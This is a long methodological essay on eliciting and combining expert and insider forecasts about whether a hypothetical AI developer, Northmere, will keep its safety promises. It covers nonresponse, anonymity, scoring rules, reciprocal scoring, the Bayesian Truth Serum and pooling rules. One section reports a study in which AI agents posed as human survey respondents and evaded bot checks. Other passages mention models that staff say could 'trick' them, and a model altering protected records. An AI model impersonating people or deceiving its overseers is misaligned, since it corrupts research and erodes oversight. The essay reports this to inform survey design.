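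**Known traits.** She can compare respondents with non-respondents on traits found in public records, as AI Impacts did. If women are 10% of the people on a list and respond at 66% of the average rate, they make up 6.6% of the respondents. Even if the share of women who are worried were 20 points lower than the share of men, correcting for women's lower response rate would change the overall share of worried people by just 0.7 points. Gender would therefore add little bias, but this comparison can't detect bias from traits that no public record contains, such as distrust of the people running the survey.

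**A paid follow-up** is the strongest of the three. She picks 300 non-respondents at random, telephones them and offers $200 each for an answer. Suppose 180 agree and 40% of them are worried. Even if she assumes nothing about the 120 who still refuse, the share among non-respondents must be between 24% and 64%, apart from sampling error. Adding the original answers gives 27–63% for everyone, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way. The range is less than half as wide as before, and the payments total $36,000, much less than AI Impacts spent on its respondents in 2023. An official with a fixed budget should probably send fewer invitations and spend more on following up with people who don't reply.

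### Insiders and anonymity

Employees who criticise their leaders under their own names risk their careers, and many prefer to stay anonymous even when many others join them. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatures on a public statement by employees of leading AI companies. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by July 28, 2026, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names, although the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed openly.

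Leaders may be guarded as well. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but he heard the same people express fear in private. If this one former employee's account is accurate, on-the-record interviews will make leaders seem calmer than they are.

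The official must confirm that her respondents work at the company, which is harder when they are anonymous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs an anonymous survey for employees of six AI developers and plans to confirm employment through "verified entry points". It also tells employees that it won't rank the companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. The official could ask an outside body to check each person's employment and give them a single-use code. If that body never sees the answers and she never sees the names, nobody can match names to answers unless she and the outside body cooperate.

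For a very sensitive yes-or-no question, such as whether employees have seen a leader override a safety objection to meet a release date, she can add randomised response. Each employee tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from heads, and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 30%. A "yes" doesn't prove that an employee has seen this happen, because the coin may have landed heads. The estimate is less precise, however. With 200 employees, the margin of error is about 13 points, compared with 6 if everyone simply told the truth.

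People who give estimates are still bound by any duty of confidentiality they have. Even a probability can reveal a secret, since an engineer who knows that the board has cancelled a product would have to put its chance of release at 0%. The official should have a lawyer check the questions and let people skip any question without saying why.

### People who come forward by themselves

In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade had filmed 22 people and released 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the chance of human extinction was about even. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

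Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It recruited through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented. Only one of the twelve, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked for Anthropic. Who stays in the job also affected the sample. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks, so colleagues who had stopped believing this about their own work may already have left.

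The interviews therefore can't show what share of developers' staff expect a catastrophe. They prove that some well-informed people expect one and said so on camera under their own names, at some personal sacrifice. Whether to believe them is a separate question. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google responded to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing by telling viewers to distrust what she said, because the laboratory pays her.

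More sources don't solve the problem. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers can't control the most advanced models, and some added that executives were out of touch with the risks. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues would have disagreed if asked.

The official can still use such testimony to work out what to ask. SMARTmania reports that Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how far competition traps them, and that they could stop on their own. This bears on whether a company is lead-first or only says it is. The official could ask a proper sample of staff how likely their company is to pause if its main rival doesn't.

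### Respondents that are not people

Anonymous online surveys have a newer weakness: AI agents can fill them in. Rilla and colleagues gave nine combinations of AI model and browser software a survey about AI and told each to pose as a person of a given age and gender. Each combination completed the survey 40 times. Three of them ran on a local computer and cost only electricity, and another cost 4 cents per survey. The human participants had earned £0.75 each, so anyone who could collect those payments using these agents would make a profit.

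The researchers built in several checks for AI agents, and no single check caught them all. Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic, caught none. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a visitor seems, caught two of the nine combinations every time and never caught three others. Two agents were detectable because they pasted in their answers. A hidden instruction on the page caught all five combinations that used an open-source browser extension. Only one agent regularly said it was an AI when asked.

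Together, the last three traps (reCAPTCHA, the pasting check and that one hidden instruction) would have caught all 360 runs. This probably won't last, because the models in the test were already old when it was published, nobody had tuned them to evade the traps, and anyone who reads the paper can now tune a model to evade them. Traps can also catch honest people, since some respondents paste in text they wrote elsewhere, and a blind person's screen reader may read out a hidden instruction.

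Written answers separated agents from people best, because the agents differed from people far more in what they wrote than in their timing or ratings. Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check, with special weight on open text, and stricter identity verification by survey platforms. The official could ask everyone to explain one of their probabilities in two sentences, which she would want to read anyway. For staff and nominated experts, sending each person a single-use code stops strangers from sending in agents, but a busy expert could still have an agent answer for them.

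Fake answers would also make people seem to agree more than they do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. If models produced 30% of the answers in a survey like that one, the mean would fall from 16.2% to 14.4% and the standard deviation from 23 points to about 20, while the median would move from 5% towards the models' 10%. Some of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, so part of this apparent agreement could come from earlier polls. However, Kauk asked the models for their own estimates, and an agent told to impersonate a retired teacher might answer differently.

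### Reporting the groups separately

Suppose the official has real answers from 20 of Northmere's staff, 80 academic researchers and 200 members of the public. On average they give 70%, 40% and 30% to the claim that Northmere will keep its promise. The mean of all 300 answers is 35%. If she had recruited 100 staff, the mean would have been 43%, even with everyone's opinion unchanged. A pooled average depends partly on how many people she managed to recruit from each group.

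Groups often differ so widely that a single average may describe nobody's view. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Kauk notes that skilled forecasters and specialists differ roughly tenfold in their estimates of extinction risk from AI.

The official should publish each group's answers separately before she combines them, along with how she found the group, how many people she invited and how many replied. If the staff are more confident than the academics, they may know something reassuring, or they may want to protect the value of their shares. She can investigate which explanation is right only if the two groups' answers are still separate. If a group is so small that publishing its answers would reveal who gave them, she should publish them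 only as part of a larger group of staff. For example, if only four members of Northmere's safety team reply and one of them gives 5%, their manager may guess who it was.

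## Rewarding honest and calibrated answers when the truth comes late or never

An engineer who owns shares in Northmere might tell the official that the company will keep its promise, even if she privately doubts it, and a campaigner who dislikes the company might exaggerate the danger. Neither loses anything by doing so. The official can discourage such answers with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. But ordinary scoring rules need an outcome, and some of the outcomes the official cares about may come years late or never.

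### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose the engineer believes there is a 70% chance that Northmere will keep its promise. If she reports 70%, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so she can expect

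0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

If she reports 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The same holds for any belief q and any report r, because the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The term q(1 − q) depends only on how uncertain she is, so her report can't change it. The other term, (r − q)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when her report, r, equals her actual belief, q.

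The official has to square the gap because, if the penalty were the plain gap, the engineer would do best to claim certainty. Her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the truthful one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many rules are strictly proper, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance that Clerk leaks a record is 5%, and one colleague says 0.1% while another says 12%. On average, the first colleague gets the better Brier score, because 0.1% is closer to 5%, but the second gets the better logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened,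 so if the leak occurs, the penalties are 6.9 for 0.1% and 2.1 for 12%. An official who mainly fears a rare disaster may prefer the logarithmic score, but she would have to forbid answers of 0%, since the penalty for a wrong one is infinite.

She also has to turn scores into money. If she pays each person $100 minus $100 times their Brier penalty, the engineer loses $4 on average by exaggerating from 70% to 90%. That loss may discourage carelessness, but it probably won't overcome loyalty to an employer or fear of a manager, so she still needs to protect people's anonymity.

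A prize for the most accurate person could encourage people to overstate their confidence. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event is 70% likely, and anyone who ties for first place shares the prize. Each can expect a hundredth of the prize if they all report 70%, but one person who reports 100% while the others report 70% has a 70% chance of winning all of it.

People who dislike risk have a reason to shift their answers toward 50% even when the official pays them individually. Under the $100 scheme, answering 50% guarantees $75, while answering 70% pays either $91 or $51. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment would do best to report about 65% when they believe 70%. Offerman et al. (2009), in *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, developed a way to measure and correct this distortion and tried it on forecasts of share prices. The correction reduced, but didn't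 eliminate, errors in how people's probabilities added up.

### Scoring the questions that resolve soon

Northmere's leaders may never have to choose between safety and their lead, so we may never learn which they would have protected. We will, however, see how often Clerk alters a protected record and whether it leaks one, so the simplest remedy is to score people's predictions on short-run indicators like these, average each person's penalties, and give more weight to the long-run opinions of those who did well.

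When there are few questions, luck can give an exaggerating forecaster the better score. If one forecaster says 70% and another says 90% for a series of independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the second forecaster has a 24% chance of the better score after four events. After twenty events, that chance is still 11%, with a further 13% chance of a tie. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that a reliable score can require waiting several months or asking a hundred or more questions that resolve soon, and that organisers may lack the resources for either. They review other signs of skill, including people's behaviour while forecasting and how their answers relate to other people's.

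The official has some reason to think that a good score reflects more than luck. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters. They describe skill as a stable trait, since people with good records tend to keep them. But their forecasters answered only geopolitical questions, whereas the official wants to go from counting altered records to judging what a board wants.

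Short-run scoring also doesn't reward or penalize the long-run answer, so an engineer could answer every scored question honestly and then flatter her employer when asked about its aims. The official can partly avoid this by calculating the probability of an aim from the scored answers, as in the earlier Bayes example, instead of relying on what people say about the aim.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

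Under Roger Cooke's classical model, the official doesn't have to wait for events. She gives experts "seed" questions, whose answers she already has or soon will have, mixed with the questions she cares about. For each unknown quantity, experts give a low, middle and high value, normally their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that experts needn't know the exact answers but should be able to give informative ranges that contain them.

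The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N seed questions, and p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

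This is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten seed questions. The true answer falls below the first expert's range once, above it once, and in each of the two middle intervals four times, so her calibration score is about 0.83. The second expert's ranges miss six of the ten answers, three below and three above, and two answers fall in each middle interval. His score is about 0.002. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and each expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. The second expert can't easily make up the difference with narrow ranges, because his calibration score is more than 400 times lower.

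The method depends on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the others. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions about the subject itself. They consider questions about its past, or predictions about a neighbouring subject, reasonable substitutes, and questions about a neighbouring subject's past a last resort. For Clerk, the official could ask how many protected records the previous version altered in 200 test runs, if the laboratory hasn't published the result. An expert who expects only one alteration may struggle to give a lower percentile that isn't zero, a difficulty Hanea and Nane describe for any small count.

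For the board's aims, the official may have to use a last resort, such as asking about a company in another industry whose internal documents a court later released. But an expert who predicts drug companies well may not understand AI developers. The formats also differ, because the seed questions are about quantities, while questions about aims call for a yes or no or a choice among several options. Hanea and Nane recommend using the same format for both, and cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

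The evidence for weighting experts by performance is encouraging but limited. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that it beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies, but the comparison used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. The paper acknowledges that analysts can rarely test the method on the quantities they wanted to know.

### Paying people to predict one another

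Reciprocal scoring needs no known answers at all. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint, propose recruiting forecasters with good records and dividing them into two independent groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group and receives a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between the two:

penalty = (own forecast − other group's median)².

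If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report accurately, the best strategy is to do the same. But other strategies can be stable too. In the preprint's example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none could gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the best outcome becomes the only stable one if at least one person always works hard, the others know this, and they all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

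Their formal model shows what could go wrong. A forecaster cares about being right, with strength α, and about matching the others, with strength π, which depends on the prize. Her best report is then a weighted average:

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so she has no reason to expect the others' estimates to differ from her own. In practice, she might have one. Suppose she gives Northmere a 30% chance of putting safety first, expects the other group to say 50%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. Her best report is then 45%. Raising the prize makes her work harder but also pulls her report further from her own belief.

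Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, on topics such as COVID-19 vaccinations, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 online participants made forecasts in early June 2021 for the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another for equal prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of "Superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. A control group received the same number of prizes by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the controls. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. On a secondary measure that used people's full ranges rather than just their middle estimates, the accuracy group did better than the matching group, at −0.61 against −0.51.

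This is good evidence that paying people to match skilled forecasters makes them try harder. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for estimating aims, because the 17 Superforecasters whom participants were paid to match were themselves competing for accuracy against real outcomes, so they had a reason to find the truth. If two groups predict each other's views of Northmere's aims, neither group has to match anything outside the exercise.

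In the preprint's second study, Superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that the two groups largely agreed, and that their ranking looked reasonable compared with the best scientific paper its writer had found. But the writer wouldn't have been very impressed by a perfect match, since the forecasters could have found the same paper. Two groups judging Northmere could likewise agree because they had read the same magazine profile.

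The method also discourages insiders from using the private knowledge for which the official recruited them. Suppose the engineer has seen the chief executive overrule a safety team. If she doesn't expect the other group to know this, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each of twenty outsiders has a 1% chance of learning about the overruled safety team, the chance that none of them does is 82%, and anyone who did might have a duty to keep it confidential.

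### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum also works without an outcome, but it doesn't reward people for agreeing with the majority. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. The information score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% choose an answer and people predicted on average that 20% would, everyone who chose it scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If people predicted 80% for the other answer and only 70% chose it, those who did score ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The full method also scores the predictions, so that people have a reason to make them carefully.

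It rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose an engineer who doubts Northmere's leaders thinks that 40% of her colleagues doubt them too, and that doubters will predict 40% while believers predict 20%. She then expects the average prediction to be about 26%, so she expects doubt to be more common than people predict. She can expect to score about 0.42 for admitting her doubt and −0.17 for hiding it. A believer who thinks that only 20% are doubters can expect 0.06 for answering honestly and −0.14 for pretending to doubt. Both can expect to score higher by telling the truth, even though the doubter believes she is in the minority.

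Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested this by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was lying or careless. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the top-scoring third of participants earned $25 each, as did a random third of the control group. People in the scored group claimed to recognise fewer fakes but about as many real items. This held even when the researchers offered everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. In another experiment, people who received payments without any explanation of the scoring claimed to recognise fewer fakes as the survey went on.

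This shows that the method can discourage false claims to knowledge, which would be useful in a survey of staff. The experiments did not test whether it helps people judge somebody else's motives better. The theory also needs a large sample, and assumes that people share the same starting beliefs and update them as ideal statisticians would. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real respondents meet these assumptions, and acknowledge that strategies other than honesty can also be stable. The official would probably struggle to explain geometric means to a board member at the start of an interview, and a review by Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive alternatives may be easier to test and apply.

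### When everyone misreads the developer

Suppose Northmere's leaders would sacrifice safety to keep their lead, but a charming interview with the chief executive has convinced nearly everyone otherwise. Both groups might then say there is an 80% chance that the leaders would put safety first. Reciprocal scoring would give everyone who says 80% a perfect score, and would give a penalty of 0.36 to a forecaster who saw through the interview and honestly says 20%.

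The Bayesian Truth Serum can fail in the same situation. If 90% of respondents say that safety comes first, and people predicted on average that 85% would, the majority score 0.06. The 10% who are right score ln(10/15), or about −0.41. They would have scored well if they had been more common than people predicted, but that depends on what respondents believe about one another, not on Northmere. The blog post *Surprising Popularity* describes a related proposal to treat surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true. It presents not needing to learn the truth later as a big advantage, but this also means that nobody may notice when the method has failed.

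Collusion is easier when no outcome can expose it. Two friends in opposite groups can agree on a number and collect reciprocal-scoring prizes without thinking about Northmere. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the groups anonymous, adding more groups, or comparing each forecast with those of randomly chosen people. Collusion can also raise scores under the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose everyone correctly predicts that 30 of 100 employees would honestly choose "safety first". If 14 others secretly agree to choose it too, the share rises to 44% and they each score ln(44/30), or about 0.38.

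The scoring can fail to reward honesty whether or not people share the same starting beliefs. If Northmere has just published a staff survey in which 30% doubted its leaders, everyone may predict 30%, whatever their own opinion. They then expect to score zero for either answer, so they gain nothing by being honest. An employee with unusual information may even have a reason to lie. Suppose she doubts the leaders but knows that most other doubters have resigned. She thinks only 10% of the remaining staff share her doubts, but expects her colleagues to predict 25%. She can then expect to score −0.92 for admitting her doubts and 0.18 for hiding them.

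The official can reduce these risks by including people with different sources and by asking everyone what evidence they relied on. If forty answers all depend on one interview, she should treat them as little more than one opinion. She could also have a later panel settle the question when more evidence is available.

### A later panel, and the LEAP dispute

Intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a later panel says. Two of the questions about Northmere will be settled this way, by nine people voting on its motives in 2029. Unlike two groups predicting each other today, the panel will have documents that respondents haven't seen. But respondents are still forecasting votes, and the official can easily mistake those forecasts for beliefs about Northmere.

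The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it reported an expected 23% share of votes for "rapid" AI progress as a 23% chance of it. The forecasts came from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three rounds. The disputed question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match.

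A footnote in the original report added to the confusion by describing the question as one about the probability of what panelists would choose. This left three versions of the question: the chance of rapid progress, the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the share of panelists who would choose it. Only the last matched what the institute had asked.

They can have very different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

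0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

This is her best answer because the institute scored the squared error. If it had scored the absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expected in the more likely case. Neither answer is her 23%, and nobody could work that out from either one without knowing how she expected the panel to vote.

A reader objected that the report had left out the words "best match". The omission mattered because respondents had to divide 100% among the three scenarios even if they expected less than the slow one described, which included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute agreed to correct the omission. The same reader then noticed the confusion between votes and probabilities. Another critic argued the point with the institute, which corrected that too.

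Correcting the description could not change the answers people had already given. The question was about three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some people may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others the vote they expected, so the published average could be a mixture of both.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel because researchers can check a forecast of votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also trusted the panel as a whole more than any one expert. Even if a stubborn panelist will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, he argued, that panelist's prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful. The critic replied that a single number can't separate the panelist's view of AI from his view of the panel,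 and suggested asking for both. Karger also said the error barely affected the report's five main findings, and the critic agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the work.

The critic's suggestion seems right for questions about aims. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 40% chance that Northmere puts safety first. He expects a majority of the 2029 panel to say so with 80% probability if it is true, and with 30% probability if it isn't, because flattering documents may mislead them. His answer about the panel should be

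0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

The official should ask for all four numbers. She wants the 40% but can only score the 50%. The 80% and 30% explain the difference and show how well he thinks the panel can tell a safe company from a reckless one. If he had said 55% and 50% instead, he would think the panel could hardly tell them apart, so its vote would give her almost no evidence about which kind of company this is.

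For aims that even the 2029 panel can't judge, she could have each panel predict the next one's estimate. *Mantic Monday 11/15* proposes doing this with prediction markets, where people predict a market's probability five years ahead, traders in that market predict another five years ahead, and so on until the answer is known. Respondents in 2027 could predict the 2029 panel's probability, and that panel could predict the 2031 panel's. Each panel would have more evidence than the last, and everyone would get a score within two years of answering. But if Northmere's internal records never become public, every panel may repeat the same mistake.

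### How forecasters did on AI in 2025

If accuracy on short-run AI questions carried over to long-run ones, the official could score people's forecasts for a year and then trust the most accurate forecasters about the distant future. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The publication AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not typical of the public or of AI researchers.

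| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
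| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were close on several benchmarks but much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The medians were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty for these medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters were bad, but they are the closest in the survey to questions about what a developer will do.

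Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated this reluctance, and that a similar mistake may have contributed a little to the low forecast for weapons. This is a rare case in which events tested a belief about developers' motives, and the forecasters seem to have been too cynical, at least about disclosure.

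The survey provides only a weak test of whether short-run accuracy carries over. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so a year of scores couldn't show which group to trust about the 2030s. One reason is that two people can expect the same benchmark results but disagree about what they mean. The official would face the same difficulty if two forecasters correctly predicted that Northmere would pause, one because she thought it put safety first and the other because he thought it feared lawsuits.

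In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for adding measures such as reciprocal scoring where objective scores aren't available. They accept that the gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, but think even these would be worthwhile. The official's contract with Northmere probably falls within that range. She has less reason to trust a good short-run record when she asks what the company would do with a system far more powerful than today's.

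### Calibration training

Scores give people a reason to be accurate, but some people may not know that their probabilities are badly calibrated. Before the survey, the official can have them practice by giving probabilities for a set of statements and then seeing which were true. Suppose the engineer gives a probability of 90% to twenty statements, and only fourteen prove true. If this pattern persists, she could lower her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.21 by saying 70% whenever she feels 90% sure.

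Hanea and Nane recommend practice questions and a short introduction to probability for experts who need it. The official has to keep the practice questions separate from the seed questions, because experts can't be tested on questions whose answers they have already seen. She should also make the practice resemble the real task. Practice on the lengths of rivers may teach experts to give wider ranges, but it won't show them how often companies keep their promises.

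More thorough training takes time. The supplement to *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues) devotes about 25 pages to one season's probability training. That much training is realistic for thirty experts who will forecast all year, but not for a thousand members of the public answering one survey. The official also shouldn't train the public if she wants to describe what they already think, because the training could change their answers.

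Training can't correct an error about Northmere that everyone shares. If the interview fooled an engineer, she is still wrong about the company after learning to say 70% instead of 90%, though she will lose less when the promise fails. The official should therefore record people's answers before and after training. If the engineer's probability falls because she realises she has been overconfident, the drop reflects better calibration, not new evidence against the company.

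## Combining many estimates into one

Five advisers estimate for the official how likely Northmere is to break its safety promise during the contract: 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The usual ways of combining these estimates give results from 10% to 20%, and she may be willing to sign the contract at 10% but not at 20%.

### What each rule assumes

The mean is 20.2%. It fits a situation in which the official thinks one adviser understands Northmere but can't tell which, so each has a one-in-five chance of being the person to believe. The mean also comes with a guarantee. Under the Brier score,

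penalty of the mean = average of the advisers' penalties − variance of their answers.

The variance here is 0.046. If Northmere keeps its promise, the advisers' penalties average 0.087 and the mean's penalty is 0.041. If it breaks the promise, those penalties are 0.683 and 0.637. Either way, the mean gives the official a lower penalty than she could expect from picking an adviser at random, though the best adviser may still have a lower one.

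The median, or middle answer, is 10%. Using the median makes sense if most advisers are roughly right and one or two may be wildly wrong or dishonest. The adviser who said 60% may have a grudge against Northmere, and the median would be the same if that adviser had said 26% or 99%. Ignoring the size of that estimate is a weakness if that adviser is the only one who has seen the board's minutes.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The official turns each probability into odds, multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root:

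(1/99 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 25/75 × 60/40)^(1/5) ≈ 0.124.

Odds of 0.124 are a probability of about 11%. This rule averages how strong each adviser thinks the evidence is. A change from 1% to 5% counts slightly more than a change from 25% to 60%, because it multiplies the odds by 5.2 instead of 4.5. The official can see how much each rule depends on the extreme answers by changing those answers one at a time.

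| Rule | Original answers | If 1% becomes 0.01% | If 60% becomes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.2% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.0% | 4.7% | 17.1% |

One very confident adviser can more than halve the geometric mean of odds, and an answer of 0% would reduce it to zero whatever the other four advisers said.

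The rules also differ in whether the order of updating and pooling matters. Suppose Northmere's head of safety resigns, and all five advisers agree that this is twice as likely if the company is going to break its promise as if it is going to keep it, so each doubles their odds of a broken promise. The geometric mean of the odds then rises to 19.9%, and the official would get the same figure by doubling the old pooled odds. With the mean, she gets 28.9% if the advisers update first and 33.6% if she doubles the pooled odds instead. An official who uses the mean should therefore keep the individual answers and update those.

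When estimates divide 100% among several options, the mean has an advantage over the median because the means always add up to 100%. For example, if three advisers are judging whether Northmere's main aim is safety, lead or profit, each might give 80% to a different aim and 10% to each of the other two. The means would then be one third each, but the medians would be 10% each and add up to only 30%.

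No rule for combining estimates is best for every purpose. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses the mean for single values, the median for skewed answers, and an equal-weight version of Cooke's model when experts give full ranges.

### Pushing the result away from 50%

Suppose five people all start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Every rule above gives 70%. But someone who had all five clues would multiply the 7-to-3 odds from each one, which gives 69 to 1, or 98.6%. The pooled figure is too cautious because each person knows only a fifth of the evidence.

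Extremizing tries to correct this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. A power of 5 would be right in this example, and a power of 2 would give only 84%. But if all five people had read the same article, they would have only one clue among them, and 70% would already be correct.

Extremizing usually pushes the estimate away from 50%, which assumes that people started there. Squaring the odds would turn the advisers' 11% into 1.5%. But the advisers may have started from a record showing that developers break 5% of such promises. In that case, what they know about Northmere has, on balance, raised their estimate, and pushing it further away from 5% gives about 23%. Before extremizing, the official should ask each adviser what they would have said about a developer they knew nothing about.

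Shared mistakes are a bigger danger. If the evidence justifies only a 40% chance that Northmere will keep its promise, but a charming interview has persuaded everyone to say 80%, squaring the odds raises the estimate to 94% and the expected Brier penalty from 0.40 to 0.53.

Asking more people helps little when their errors are similar. If n people's errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

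n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred respondents are worth about three independent ones, and so are a thousand. People who judge a company's aims from outside mostly rely on the same interviews and news reports, so their errors probably do correlate.

The official could choose the power that would have scored best on questions that have already resolved. But a power that works for questions about benchmark scores may not suit questions about a board's motives. Without a long record on similar questions, she should use the pooled figure without adjusting it.

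### When the average hides two opinions

Twenty people estimate how likely Northmere is to hold back a dangerous model when no law requires it to. Ten consider the company reckless and say 10%, while the other ten consider it careful and say 90%. The mean is 50%, which none of them gave as an estimate.

If the official trusts both camps equally and must place a single bet, 50% is still the right probability to use. It is a bad description of what people think, however, and it doesn't tell her how to learn from events. Suppose Northmere does hold back a model. The careful camp predicted this with nine times the probability that the reckless camp did, so her confidence in the careful camp's view should rise from 50% to 90%. Her estimate for the next dangerous model then becomes

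0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

If all twenty had said 50% because they thought Northmere decided each case on a whim, she would have learned almost nothing from the same event.

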